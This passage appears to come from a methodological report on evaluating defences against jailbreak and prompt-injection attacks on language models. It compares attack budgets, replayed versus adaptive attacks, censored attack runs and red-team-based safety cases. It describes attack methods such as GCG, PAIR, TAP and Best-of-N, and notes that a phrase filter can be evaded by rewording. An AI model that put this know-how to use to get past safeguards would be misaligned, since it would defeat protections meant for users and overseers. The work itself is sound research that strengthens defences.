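The prior probability that a defence's accuracy is badly overstated should therefore depend on the type of defence. A low prior is reasonable for a standard adversarially trained classifier, but the prior should be high for a new detector tested only on old attacks. Evaluators who cannot settle on a value can report the result for several.

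| Prior | After a failure with d = 0.04 | d = 0.26 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

After a weak search finds nothing, a reader's estimate of a defence's robustness still depends almost entirely on their prior. Two readers who disagree about the defence will still disagree after the search, so the evaluator would do better to improve the search than to argue about the prior.

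### Defences that have held so far

A later re-test found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven of the twelve defences on two small language models. On one model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The adaptive attacks ran on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the two rates are not directly comparable. One of the six adaptive attacks used the search settings from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which suggests that the effectiveness of a published search method depends on the model and task.

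He and colleagues also propose a defence, RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. In their own tests, each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. If each attack ran on the same 40 cases, these averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs. An attacker who tried all six could then have succeeded on up to 7 of the 40 cases (17.5%) on one model and 9 (22.5%) on the other, if no two attacks succeeded on the same case. RETA's training attacks were optimised against a frozen earlier model rather than the model in training, so the good record of adversarial training for images may not extend to it.

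*RATION* (2026) describes a system that controls what an AI agent may access according to risk. Its developers attacked it with a version of the search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, allowing up to 200 runs of the agent per task. The search succeeded on 15.7% of tasks, and a second adaptive method succeeded on 12.0%. These rates are low for attacks designed to break the system, but again the developers ran the tests themselves.

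The share of tasks on which a search succeeds equals the share that have a witness multiplied by the search power. If the power against RATION was 0.69, as in the 29 contest scenarios, about 23% of the tasks had a witness. If it was 0.2, about 79% did. Human testers working on the same tasks could help narrow this range, because each witness they found and the search missed would be a known search failure.

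## Matching attack budgets between defended and undefended systems

The power of a search depends on how much effort goes into it, so an evaluator comparing a defended system with an undefended one has to decide how much effort to put into attacking each. The evaluator can make the two amounts equal in several ways, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same defence.

### What an evaluator can hold equal

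| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Optimisation steps | Model evaluations in each step |
| Queries to the target | Computation per query, work by helper models, information in each reply |
| Computation | Number of attempts, human skill |
| Money | Prices, and who pays for the defence |
| Human hours | Expertise, and familiarity with the defence |
| Tuning effort | How good the starting settings were |
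| Access to the system | How useful that access is against each system |

Steps are the easiest unit of attack budget to count, but often the least comparable, because attacks differ in how many queries they make per step. GCG is an attack on language models that uses gradients to choose a short string to append to a request. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, it normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one string. An attack that has a helper model rewrite the request may query the target only once per step.

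A defence can also increase the computation needed for each attack step. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model before the classifier sees the result. The evaluation in *ADBM* (2024) used 200 attack steps, 20 random samples per step and 100 denoising steps per sample, or 400,000 network calls per image. Attacking the classifier alone for 200 steps would take about 200 calls.

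Evaluators test fewer inputs when attacks require this many resources. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion defence that processed 16 images per GPU per day. The attack ran on two GPUs for two days, enough for 64 images, and a success rate measured on that many has a standard error of up to about six percentage points. He and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, also because of the resources required.

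Matching attacks by the number of queries to the target leaves out the work they do elsewhere. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five prompt-injection attacks and allowed each the same number of runs of the target agent. Two of the attacks also train a model to write injections, and AutoDojo itself uses a large commercial model to write them, but none of this work counts as a run of the target.

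Queries also differ in the information they return. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search against detectors received each detector's confidence score, which an undefended system does not have. Other defences return only a standard refusal, and the attacker learns less from that than from an ordinary answer.

The dollar cost of an attack depends on how the attacker works, so budgets measured in dollars are not automatically comparable. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost in dollars of finding a reusable jailbreak for each model and type of harm. For the same safeguard, it gives one estimate for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before confirming the promising ones, and another for an attacker who runs the full test on every candidate.

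### One defence, several results

Suppose each query succeeds with probability 1% on the undefended system and 0.5% on the defended one, and a defended query takes four times as much computation as an undefended one. If the queries are independent and all goals are equally hard, the probability that at least one of n queries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success probability of a single query.

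| What the evaluator matches | Undefended queries | Defended queries | Undefended success | Defended success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 400 | 400 | 98.2% | 86.5% |
| Computation | 400 | 100 | 98.2% | 39.4% |
| Queries, at a larger budget | 4,000 | 4,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The defence lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points, by 59 points or by almost nothing. All three results are correct, and a developer who reported only the 59-point drop would make the defence look best.

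Matching attack budgets by computation makes slow defences look stronger. If a defence quadrupled the computation per query but left the success probability at 1%, the attacker would get 100 queries instead of 400 and succeed 63.4% of the time instead of 98.2%. The defence would seem to prevent about a third of attacks, although a delay would do the same. *ADBM* reports a real example. The number of denoising steps made no significant difference to robustness under its thorough attack, but more steps greatly increased the computation the attack needed. With five steps, the attack needed about as much computation as AutoAttack.

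Computation matters to attackers only if they pay for it. If a company runs the defence on its own servers and charges the same price per query with or without it, an attacker with a fixed sum of money can make 400 queries against either system.

Even when the attacker does pay for the defence, the evaluator should measure the cost ratio instead of inferring it from the design. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) covers ECSO, a defence in which a model checks its own answer and makes two more calls if the check flags it. One query can take four calls, but the measured cost was typically only 1.1 to 2.3 times that of the undefended model. At a ratio of 1.4, roughly the median, an attacker in the example could make 286 defended queries and would succeed 76.2% of the time. The ratio depends on how often the check flags an answer, so the evaluator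 should measure it on attacks rather than ordinary traffic.

### The claim decides the match

If the claim is that a defence makes attacks require more of some resource, both searches need the same amount of that resource. Otherwise the difference in success may come from the difference in effort. The evaluator should state the amount and what it includes, such as helper models, tuning and abandoned runs. The resource should also be in limited supply for the attacker. If a service closes accounts after 100 queries and attackers cannot easily open new ones, the systems in the example should be compared at 100 queries each, where the rates are 63.4% and 39.4%.

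A claim that the defence leaves some goals with no successful attack is different, because whether such an attack exists does not depend on the search budget. In the example, every goal has a successful attack on both systems, but at 400 queries each, the search misses 13.5% of the goals on the defended system and 1.8% on the undefended one. The evaluator could mistake the extra misses on the defended system for goals that the defence has made impossible.

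The search needs about 802 queries to reach 98.2% on the defended system, which is twice the queries and eight times the computation. Defences usually increase both because they add constraints. To support a claim about whether an attack exists, the evaluator should therefore run each search until it stops improving and expect to use more queries and computation on the defended system. That system may also require new loss functions, more restarts and a better way to balance the constraints, as well as more steps.

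A practical test is to double the budget and check for new witnesses. Doubling from 400 to 800 queries raises the defended rate from 86.5% to 98.2%, so 400 was too few. Doubling again to 1,600 raises it to 99.97%. If the defence had instead made half the goals impossible and left the others at 1% per query, the average success rate per query would still be 0.5%, but the share of goals reached would be 49.1% after 400 queries and would never exceed 50%.

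A curve that levels off may still reflect a search failure, because a broken search can also level off. A planted-solution test with the defence in place can catch some of these cases, and using varied attacks also helps. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds sets of image attacks for increasing query budgets. Each set contains the previous one, so a larger budget keeps every witness that a smaller one found. The larger sets came closer to the best result from any attack in the pool, but an attack outside the pool might do better.

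### Why replayed attacks flatter a defence

Evaluators can save effort by collecting attacks that worked on the undefended system and replaying them on the defended one, but the defence may not cause all of the resulting drop in success. Suppose a language model's answers vary between runs and each collected text works on the undefended system 30% of the time. The recorded success rate on that system is 100%, because the evaluator kept only texts that had succeeded. If the evaluator replayed them on that system, they would succeed about 30% of the time. The evaluator should therefore replay the texts on both systems and compare the two new rates.

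The larger problem is that the search used its whole budget to find attacks that work on the undefended system and none of it to get past the defence. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

| | Success on the undefended system | Success on the defended system |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tuned on the undefended system | 90% | 10% |
| Attacks tuned on the defended system | 70% | 55% |

Replaying attacks tuned on the undefended system suggests that the defence lowers the success rate from 90% to 10%. Tuning attacks on each system gives a drop from 90% to 55%. The drop may be smaller still, because the attacks tuned on the defended system may have missed some goals that the replayed attacks achieved. Replaying in the other direction would understate the defence's effect, suggesting a drop from only 70% to 55%.

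Replays of attacks tuned on a different model are harder still to interpret. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection with attacks that people had adapted to other models. Without the defence, only 7.0% of these attacks worked, which left the defence little to prevent. The "undefended" system also had two protections, because the test scenario included a warning to the model and a reminder not to follow embedded instructions. Removing both raised the success rate to 25.4% on 256 cases. *CounterSteer* rightly describes the experiment as a replay, not a test against attackers who adapt to the defence.

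### Matching the tuning effort

Using the same default settings on both systems does not tune the attack equally well for each. Researchers have spent years adjusting standard attacks to ordinary models, so the defaults already suit the undefended system. An attack on the defended system may need a different step size or loss.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) used a program to choose among four standard attacks on image classifiers and tune their settings for each defence. Measured robustness was 5.5% lower on average, and up to 17.3% lower, than with the best default attack. The tuned attacks typically took steps about four times as large as those of the default attacks. They also took at least 60 steps instead of 40, so some of the drop came from extra computation.

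Attacks differ in how much tuning they need. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports that a widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner lost a further 16% of its performance when the same setting was used for every model. It lost almost half its performance when the learning rate was ten times too high or too low. If the best setting for the defended system is that far from the default, even a large number of queries may achieve little.

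Tuning can also use far more queries than the final test. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 settings on 50 practice goals with 400 queries per goal, then runs the best setting on 100 new goals with the same limit. The tuning takes 400,000 queries and the final test takes 40,000. A report that gives the budget as "400 queries per goal" leaves out the tuning queries, which make up most of the total.

If the claim is about how much effort an attack takes, the evaluator should try the same number of settings on each system, use practice goals to choose the best, and report the total. The settings should cover a wide range, since a narrow range around the defaults would favour the search on the undefended system. If the claim is about whether a successful attack exists, the evaluator should keep tuning the search on each system until tuning no longer helps.

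### One attack for every defence, or one for each

Some evaluators use the same attacks on every defence. In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) argue that comparing defences is meaningless if one faces a stronger attack than another. They tested six conditions, including no defence, on two small language models. The attacks tried to make a model follow an instruction hidden in a document, reveal another customer's secret or choose a forbidden action. Each condition faced the same 48 attacks, together with harmless versions of the same tasks.

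The attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time with no defence and 43.8% of the time when markers separated untrusted text from instructions. A filter for suspicious phrases reduced the rate to 4.2%, and a combination of defences reduced it to zero. Since the attacks were identical, their strength cannot explain the differences. The test is easy to repeat, so it is useful for checking whether a new version of a defence is worse than the last.

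The filter's 4.2% applies only to attacks worded like those tested. The filter checks for commanding language and the names of forbidden actions, so an attacker who knew this could try other wording. Alpay and Alpay exclude disguised text and attackers who adapt over several turns. The combined defence's zero is better supported, because the defence removed the secret or the forbidden action from the text every time before the model read it, so the model could produce it only by guessing. This holds however persuasive the attack is, but only if the defence finds every copy, including any disguised ones.

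*The Attacker Moves Second* takes the opposite approach. The team chose the attack it thought most likely to break each defence and did not try to limit computation. It says it wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. It also argues that a defence that takes a few days of GPU time to break is very different from cryptography, which would take more computation to break than anyone has.

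These approaches conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Running the same attack against each defence can show which one handles a particular set of texts better, but not how well either withstands attackers who adapt to it. An attack fitted to a defence, with no budget limit, can show that the defence fails, but it reveals little about which of two broken defences would delay an attacker longer.

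A compromise is to match the search procedure and its budget but let the attack vary. Ma and colleagues do this in six rounds. In each round, a language model reads the five best injections so far with their scores, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new injection. Its only feedback is how often each injection succeeded, and it is not told which defence is in use. The table compares the results with those of a fixed attack, both against agents based on GPT-4o-mini.

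| Defence | Fixed attack | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard looked safest of the three against the fixed attack, but ProtectAI did better against fitted attacks. The fitted attacks' success rates are probably underestimates, since six rounds is a small search and *The Attacker Moves Second* reported a 71% success rate against PIGuard in a different setup.

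Against some weak defences, the fitted attack did worse than the fixed one. Ma and colleagues explain that they required each new injection to differ from all the starting texts, so the search could not return the fixed attack even when nothing worked better. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, an evaluator should count a goal as reached if either attack succeeds.

*Dashed Line Defense* applies a similar rule to image classifiers. It allows 1,500 queries against each defence, tries several attack tactics and reports the lowest accuracy for each defence. The most damaging tactic differed between defences, so using any single tactic would have favoured some of them.

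### Measuring risk against computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compare attacks by how much computation they use. They estimate that running a model once takes 2NL arithmetic operations, where N is its number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens. They add up the operations used for the target, any helper model, the gradients and the judge that scores each answer. They plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation used so far.

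The study covers ten models and three attacks. JailBroken applies a randomly chosen template, PAIR has a second model rewrite the request, and GCG uses gradients. Each attack had at most ten steps, and the researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds. The clearest comparison of an undefended and a defended system is between Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version of it with extra safety training. The study measures compute in TFLOPs, or trillions of floating-point operations.

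| Attack | Cost to reach 50% success, Qwen3-4B | Same, SafeRL | Success after ten steps, Qwen3-4B | Same, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | not reached | 189.0 | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken | 21.2 | 24.5 | 86% | 83% |

Safety training increased the budget PAIR needed by 43% and the budget JailBroken needed by 16%, but it made the model more vulnerable to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because SafeRL was trained on natural-language attacks, while GCG produces strings that look nothing like natural language. Against PAIR, the ordinary model was safer at low budgets and SafeRL was safer at higher ones, so a test at a single budget could have made either model look safer.

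The same method showed that later training does not always increase the compute an attack needs. For the Tulu 3 model, reaching 50% with JailBroken took 52.4 TFLOPs after the first training stage, which used example answers, 40.9 after the second and 25.7 after the third. The compute needed also varied by a factor of about five between types of harm on the same model.

"Not reached" in the table means not reached in ten steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues' version of GCG tried 128 candidates per step, or 1,280 in all, compared with 256,000 at the usual settings, so the result is little evidence about whether GCG could eventually succeed on more than half the requests. They also acknowledge that they used no attacks tailored to a defence, which would probably need smaller budgets.

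Their unit of compute has some of the problems of the four-to-one example. The compute GCG needed to reach 50% rose about twentyfold, from 20.0 TFLOPs on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 399.7 TFLOPs on the one with 7 billion. The paper's formulas and typical text lengths imply that a single GCG step takes about five times as much compute on the larger model, even if both models are equally easy to fool. Only the remaining factor of about four suggests that the larger model is more resistant.

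The judge accounts for much of the compute used by attacks that need little of it. On the smallest model, ten JailBroken attempts would use at most about 3.2 TFLOPs on the target itself. The reported total for reaching 50% is 8.2 TFLOPs, so most of it must come from the judge, which has 8 billion parameters. An attacker who could recognise a useful answer by reading it would not need to run the judge.

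### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each reported rate accurately measures its quantity (measurement validity). A large sample does not help if the two rates measure different things.

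The main example from Chouldechova and colleagues compares two attacks on a Llama 2 model, Generation Exploitation and GCG, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 generation settings and kept the best of the 392. GCG got one answer per request, from its final string. If every answer had a 1% chance of success, the best of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. They suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from different stages of its search.

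They also tested repetition alone by sending each unmodified request 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model, at a setting that makes its answers highly varied. This succeeded on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with about 50 attempts per request, while the baseline had used only one. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the jailbreak method may have added little beyond repetition.

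A shared judge does not guarantee valid measurement either. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose α is 50% on two systems. A judge with rates of 76% and 16% on the first would report 46%, while rates of 90% and 30% on the second would give 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. This could easily affect tests of a defence, because a defence often changes how answers are written. The evaluator should therefore check the judge separately on defended and undefended answers.

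The number and arrangement of attempts can strongly affect a comparison. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows this in an experiment that tested two attacks on the Vicuna-7B model with 50 harmful requests. One attack, DeepInception, wraps a request in a fictional story, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Protocol | DeepInception | Success | Rewriting | Success |
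|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One answer | 32% | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% |
| Revised | Five answers | 66% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |

The ranking reversed when the revised protocol limited each attack to five candidate answers. Nguyen and colleagues caution that this limit did not equalise total computation, since the rewriting attack also uses the model to rewrite requests and check for refusals. The revised protocol also cut that attack's starting points from five to one, so the change in the number of answers cannot explain the whole result. They did not repeat the experiment to measure random variation. The test compares two attacks on one model, but the same reversal could occur between two defences if the evaluator allowed a different number of attempts against each.

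DeepInception's results also show that the success rate at one budget can't be reliably calculated from the rate at another. If every request had a 32% chance of success per answer, at least one of five independent answers would succeed 85.5% of the time. The measured rate was 66%, probably because some requests were much harder than others.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack. With one answer per request, one of their judges, a Qwen3 model, counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, it counted successes on half the requests, and a rough manual check put the share at 42%. If an evaluator allowed 100 answers per request on the undefended model but only one on a defended version, a defence that did nothing could appear to reduce the success rate from 50% to zero.

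## Comparing systems when some attacks never succeed

Giving two systems the same number of attempts makes the comparison fairer, but the number the evaluator chooses can determine which system looks better. Some attacks also fail even with the most attempts the evaluator can run, which leaves the average number of attempts needed for a success unknown.

### Success at every budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) compared eleven attacks on language models, allowing each up to 100 calls to the target per harmful request. It counted every response from the target as a call, including refusals and responses used to warm up an attack, and counted calls to helper models separately. Each run ended at its first success.

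One comparison used 200 requests and the model Llama 3.1 8B. Within 5 calls, TAP, in which a helper model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of the requests. Best-of-N, which sends random variations of the request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, TAP reached 91.5% and Best-of-N 96.0%. TAP led by 34 requests at 5 calls and trailed by nine at 100, and chance could more easily explain the smaller gap. However, the same reversal appears in the averages over five models on a different set of 100 requests.

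| Calls allowed | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% | 24.4% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% | 33.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% | 77.2% |

To draw such a curve, the evaluator records which call first succeeded for each request, then plots the share of requests with a success within each budget. The curve can never fall, but it can go flat because the attack has run out of candidates. CodeAttack, for example, has eight fixed templates, so its success rate after 100 calls is the same as after eight.

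He, Wen and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times to see how much the curves depended on the choice of requests. The overall shapes stayed similar, although the ranges for some attacks overlapped. This check does not cover variation from rerunning the attacks or from the judge's mistakes.

These curves compare attacks on the same model, but they can also compare defences, with one curve for the undefended system and one for each defended system. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) report enough figures in *TRACE* to do this for a model trained to look for signs of manipulation before it answers. They attacked the model with AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that develops its own attack strategies, on 120 harmful requests.

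| Attempts allowed | Undefended | With TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 38.3% |

From the first row alone, a reader would conclude that few attacks get past the defence. By ten attempts, the undefended curve has little room left to rise while the defended one is still rising, so the gap of about 52 points would probably shrink with more attempts.

A single number is easier to report than a curve, but it depends on a judgement about which budgets matter. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a success rate discounted by the number of steps. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tried up to ten attack strategies per request and added up the success rates after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. A higher total means attacks succeed earlier or more often.

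That total gives every budget up to the cap equal weight, which can hide a reversal. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP used an average of 16.2 calls per request and Best-of-N used 27.4, with each failure counted as 100 calls. A request that takes k calls counts as a success at 100 − k of the 99 budgets below the cap. Averaged over those budgets, TAP's success rate was therefore about 85% and Best-of-N's about 73%. TAP is well ahead on this measure, although its success rate at the cap was lower than Best-of-N's.

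### Attacks that have not succeeded yet

If an attack has made 100 queries without success, the evaluator knows only that success would take more than 100 queries, if it ever came. Statisticians call this a censored observation. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) address the same problem in predicting how many steps an AI agent will need for an ordinary task. They note that treating every stopped run as longer than predicted makes the predictions too cautious, while ignoring the unseen overruns makes them too low.

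Averaging only over successful attacks makes a defence look easier to break than it is, because the successes tend to come from the easier goals and the average leaves out the effort spent on the others. Miah and colleagues report an average of 3.5 attempts on the undefended model and 8.0 with TRACE. These averages fit the success rates above if each failure counts as ten attempts, and the rest of this table follows from that assumption.

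| Summary of the same experiment | Undefended | With TRACE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts, successes only | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Average attempts, failures counted as ten | 3.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| All attempts divided by successes | 3.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |

The average in the middle row can never exceed ten, however strong the defence is. *Fair ASR* reports an extreme case in which Rainbow Teaming never succeeded against the model gpt-oss-120b, so its reported average of 100 calls is the cap.

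Readers can also use the cap to check reported averages. *Fair ASR* reports that the attack GPTFuzzer succeeded on 3% of requests and used an average of 61.4 calls. The paper specifies that each failure counts as 100 calls, so the failures alone should add 97 calls to the average. The reported average can't be right under that rule, perhaps because some runs ended early and the researchers recorded their actual length.

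A survival curve shows the share of goals that the attack has not yet achieved at each budget, which is one minus the success rate. If every failed run stops at the same cap, as in Talokar and colleagues' study, the evaluator can draw the curve by counting. If runs stop at different points, evaluators usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which calculates survival one stage at a time from only the runs still going at that stage.

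Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 goals within 50 queries. The evaluator then stops work on 20 of the remaining 60 goals and continues with the other 40, and the attack succeeds on 20 of those by query 100. The share of goals surviving the first 50 queries is 0.6, and half of the continued goals survive the next 50, so the estimated survival at 100 queries is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the estimated success rate is 70%. Without any assumption about the 20 stopped goals, the success rate could be anywhere from 60%, if the attack would have succeeded on none of them, to 80%, if it would have succeeded on all.

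The 70% estimate is right only if the stopped runs resemble those that continued, and this assumption may well not hold for attacks. A human tester is likely to abandon the goals that seem hopeless, in which case the true rate is closer to 60%. A service might instead ban the accounts that were making the most progress, and the estimate would then be too low.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing at random which runs to continue. Maor Lotan and colleagues give each run a known probability of continuing and then give more weight to the runs that do. Suppose the attacks on 60 goals have not succeeded after 100 queries, and the evaluator can continue only 15 of them to 1,000 queries. If the 15 are a random sample and 6 succeed, the estimate is that 24 of the 60 would have succeeded, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 41. If the evaluator had picked the 15 most promising attacks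 and 12 had succeeded, the same calculation would give 48, which would probably be far too high.

Even when runs are stopped at random, enough of them must be long. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates how many answers a model gives to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. If the evaluator draws the run limits without regard to the prompt, few runs last long enough to be informative about prompts that fail late. Those few runs then receive very large weights, which makes the estimates unreliable.

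Survival methods can also compare systems directly. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds when all earlier ones have failed. Talokar and colleagues fit a model in which the language of the attack multiplies the hazard by a constant factor, and an evaluator could model the effect of a defence in the same way. Survival curves that cross don't fit this model, so the evaluator should plot the curves first.

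### The cost of each success

In *TRACE*, Miah and colleagues divide the average spending per goal by the success rate, which gives the total spending, including on failed attempts, per success. They then divide the result for the defended system by the result for the undefended one. Across seven attacks that unfold over several messages or attempts, this ratio ranged from 3.1 to 122 for their defence.

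The ratio of 122 is based on two successes with the defence in place. The ICON attack succeeded on 86.7% of the 120 requests without the defence and on 1.7% with it. With the same effort but one success instead of two, the ratio would be about 244, and with three it would be about 81. The seven ratios are also hard to compare, because Miah and colleagues measured effort in conversation turns for some attacks and in independent attempts or rounds of search for others.

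The ratio can also depend on the cap. Suppose each query has a 1% chance of success on the undefended system, and the defence makes half the goals impossible without affecting the rest. The undefended system takes an average of 100 queries per success, whatever the cap. With a cap of 100 queries per goal, the defended system takes 258 queries per success, so the ratio is 2.6. With a cap of 1,000, it takes 1,100 and the ratio is 11, because the attacker spends ten times as many queries on each impossible goal. A developer could therefore make the same defence look about four times as hard to break by raising the cap.

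Cost per success can be low even when most attacks fail. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured how much language-model agents spend on hacking challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.42 per solved challenge but solved only 9.4% of the challenges, while GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 and solved 94.1%. Sol refused in 106 of its 117 runs, and each refusal ended the run at almost no cost. A defence that ends failed attacks quickly could look weak for the same reason, so evaluators should report success rates alongside cost per success.

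If no attack on the defended system succeeds, the average number of queries per success is undefined, but an evaluator can still calculate a lower bound under strong assumptions. Suppose attacks on the undefended system use an average of 10 queries per goal and succeed on 90% of goals, which is 11.1 queries per success. On the defended system, the evaluator makes 100 queries on each of 50 goals and none succeeds. If all 5,000 queries are independent and have the same chance of success, the 95% upper bound on that chance is about 0.06%. A success would then take at least about 1,670 queries on average, roughly 150 times as many as on the undefended system.

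If some goals are easier than others, the 5,000 queries are not interchangeable, and the evaluator has only 50 independent results. These support only the claim that the attack succeeds on at most 5.8% of such goals within 100 queries. It might succeed on 5.8% of goals with the very first query and never on the rest, since a sample of 50 would miss all the weak goals about 5% of the time. An attacker who tried each goal once and moved on would then need about 17 queries per success, about one and a half times as many as without the defense. The evaluator should therefore report the 5.8% bound, and should claim a ratio of 150 only with evidence that the goals are about equally hard.

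### Applying a lower cap to finished runs

Running every attack again at each budget is expensive. Kassianik and colleagues instead applied a cap of $0.80 to finished runs, using the spending records to count a run as a failure if it had spent more than that before finishing.

| Agent | Challenges solved within $0.80 | Challenges solved in the full run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
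| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% |

This compares each run with itself, so differences in luck between separate runs can't affect the result, but it can only lower a budget. DeepSeek v4 Pro's original cap was $0.75, so the new cap cut nothing off, and the last row does not show that extra money is useless to it.

Measuring performance at a higher budget requires new runs. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 on a set of security investigations, its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%. The 95% interval for the change was −4.9 to +6.9 points. Separate runs can vary so much that the run with the higher cap cost less in total.

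The agents did not know their cost budget, so a lower cap would not have changed what they did before reaching it. Attackers who know their limit may plan differently. For example, an attack might explore the system for 60 queries and succeed at query 70. It counts as a failure under a retrospective cap of 50, but an attacker with only 50 queries might have explored for 20 and still succeeded. An attacker can always follow the original plan and stop at the cap, so the success rate under a retrospective cap is a lower estimate of what good planning could achieve. If attacks on the defended system need more exploration, retrospective caps will also make the defence look better at small budgets than it is.

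The left-hand end of the *Fair ASR* curves needs the same caution, because He, Wen and colleagues set up their attacks for runs of up to 100 calls. One of these attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo, starts with four warm-up rounds that count towards the total, and an attacker with only five calls would probably skip most of them. A sensible compromise is to rerun the attacks at two or three important budgets, telling the attacker the limit each time, and fill in the rest of the curve from replays.

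### From red-team effort to attacker cost

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer does not have to show that no attack exists if attacks take enough effort to deter the people who would use them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. It concerns novices with less than $30,000 who would spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

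Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Members of a red team then try to get the answers, and the developer plots the number of requests each member has gotten answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. An answer earns partial credit if it is less helpful than the unprotected model's answer. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the search, so the developer instead adds time to their totals whenever a real user would have been banned. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to find out how much time a ban should add.

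The developer extends these curves beyond the time tested and uses them to estimate how much the safeguards delay an attacker. Let p_pre(t) be the chance of causing the harm after time t with the unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) the chance with the protected one. If a novice makes Q requests per day and needs time E(r) to evade the safeguards for r requests, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

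For example, an attacker who makes two requests per day to the unprotected assistant needs 30 days to make 60 requests. If evading the safeguards adds a day and a half per request, the attacker needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards reduce the risk to the extent that attackers give up before then.

To estimate the remaining risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long different attackers would persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage from a success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the risk the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the risk without the assistant uses p_pre, which is the curve for the unprotected assistant. Taken literally, it would make the added risk zero or negative whenever the safeguards cause any delay. The paper's definitions call for the curve with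 no assistant at all.)

This argument needs only a lower bound on the attacker's effort, and attacks that have not yet succeeded can provide one. If ten testers each spend 40 hours without getting the system to fulfill a request, and their chance of success per hour is constant and equal, the 95% lower bound on the average time per success is about 134 hours. That is only a third of the 400 hours they worked in total, and the bound would be weaker still if some testers were much more skilled than others.

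The harder problem is that once one person finds an attack and shares it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release and search the internet and black markets for attacks. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit after the safeguards failed completely, because attackers still needed time to complete their projects.

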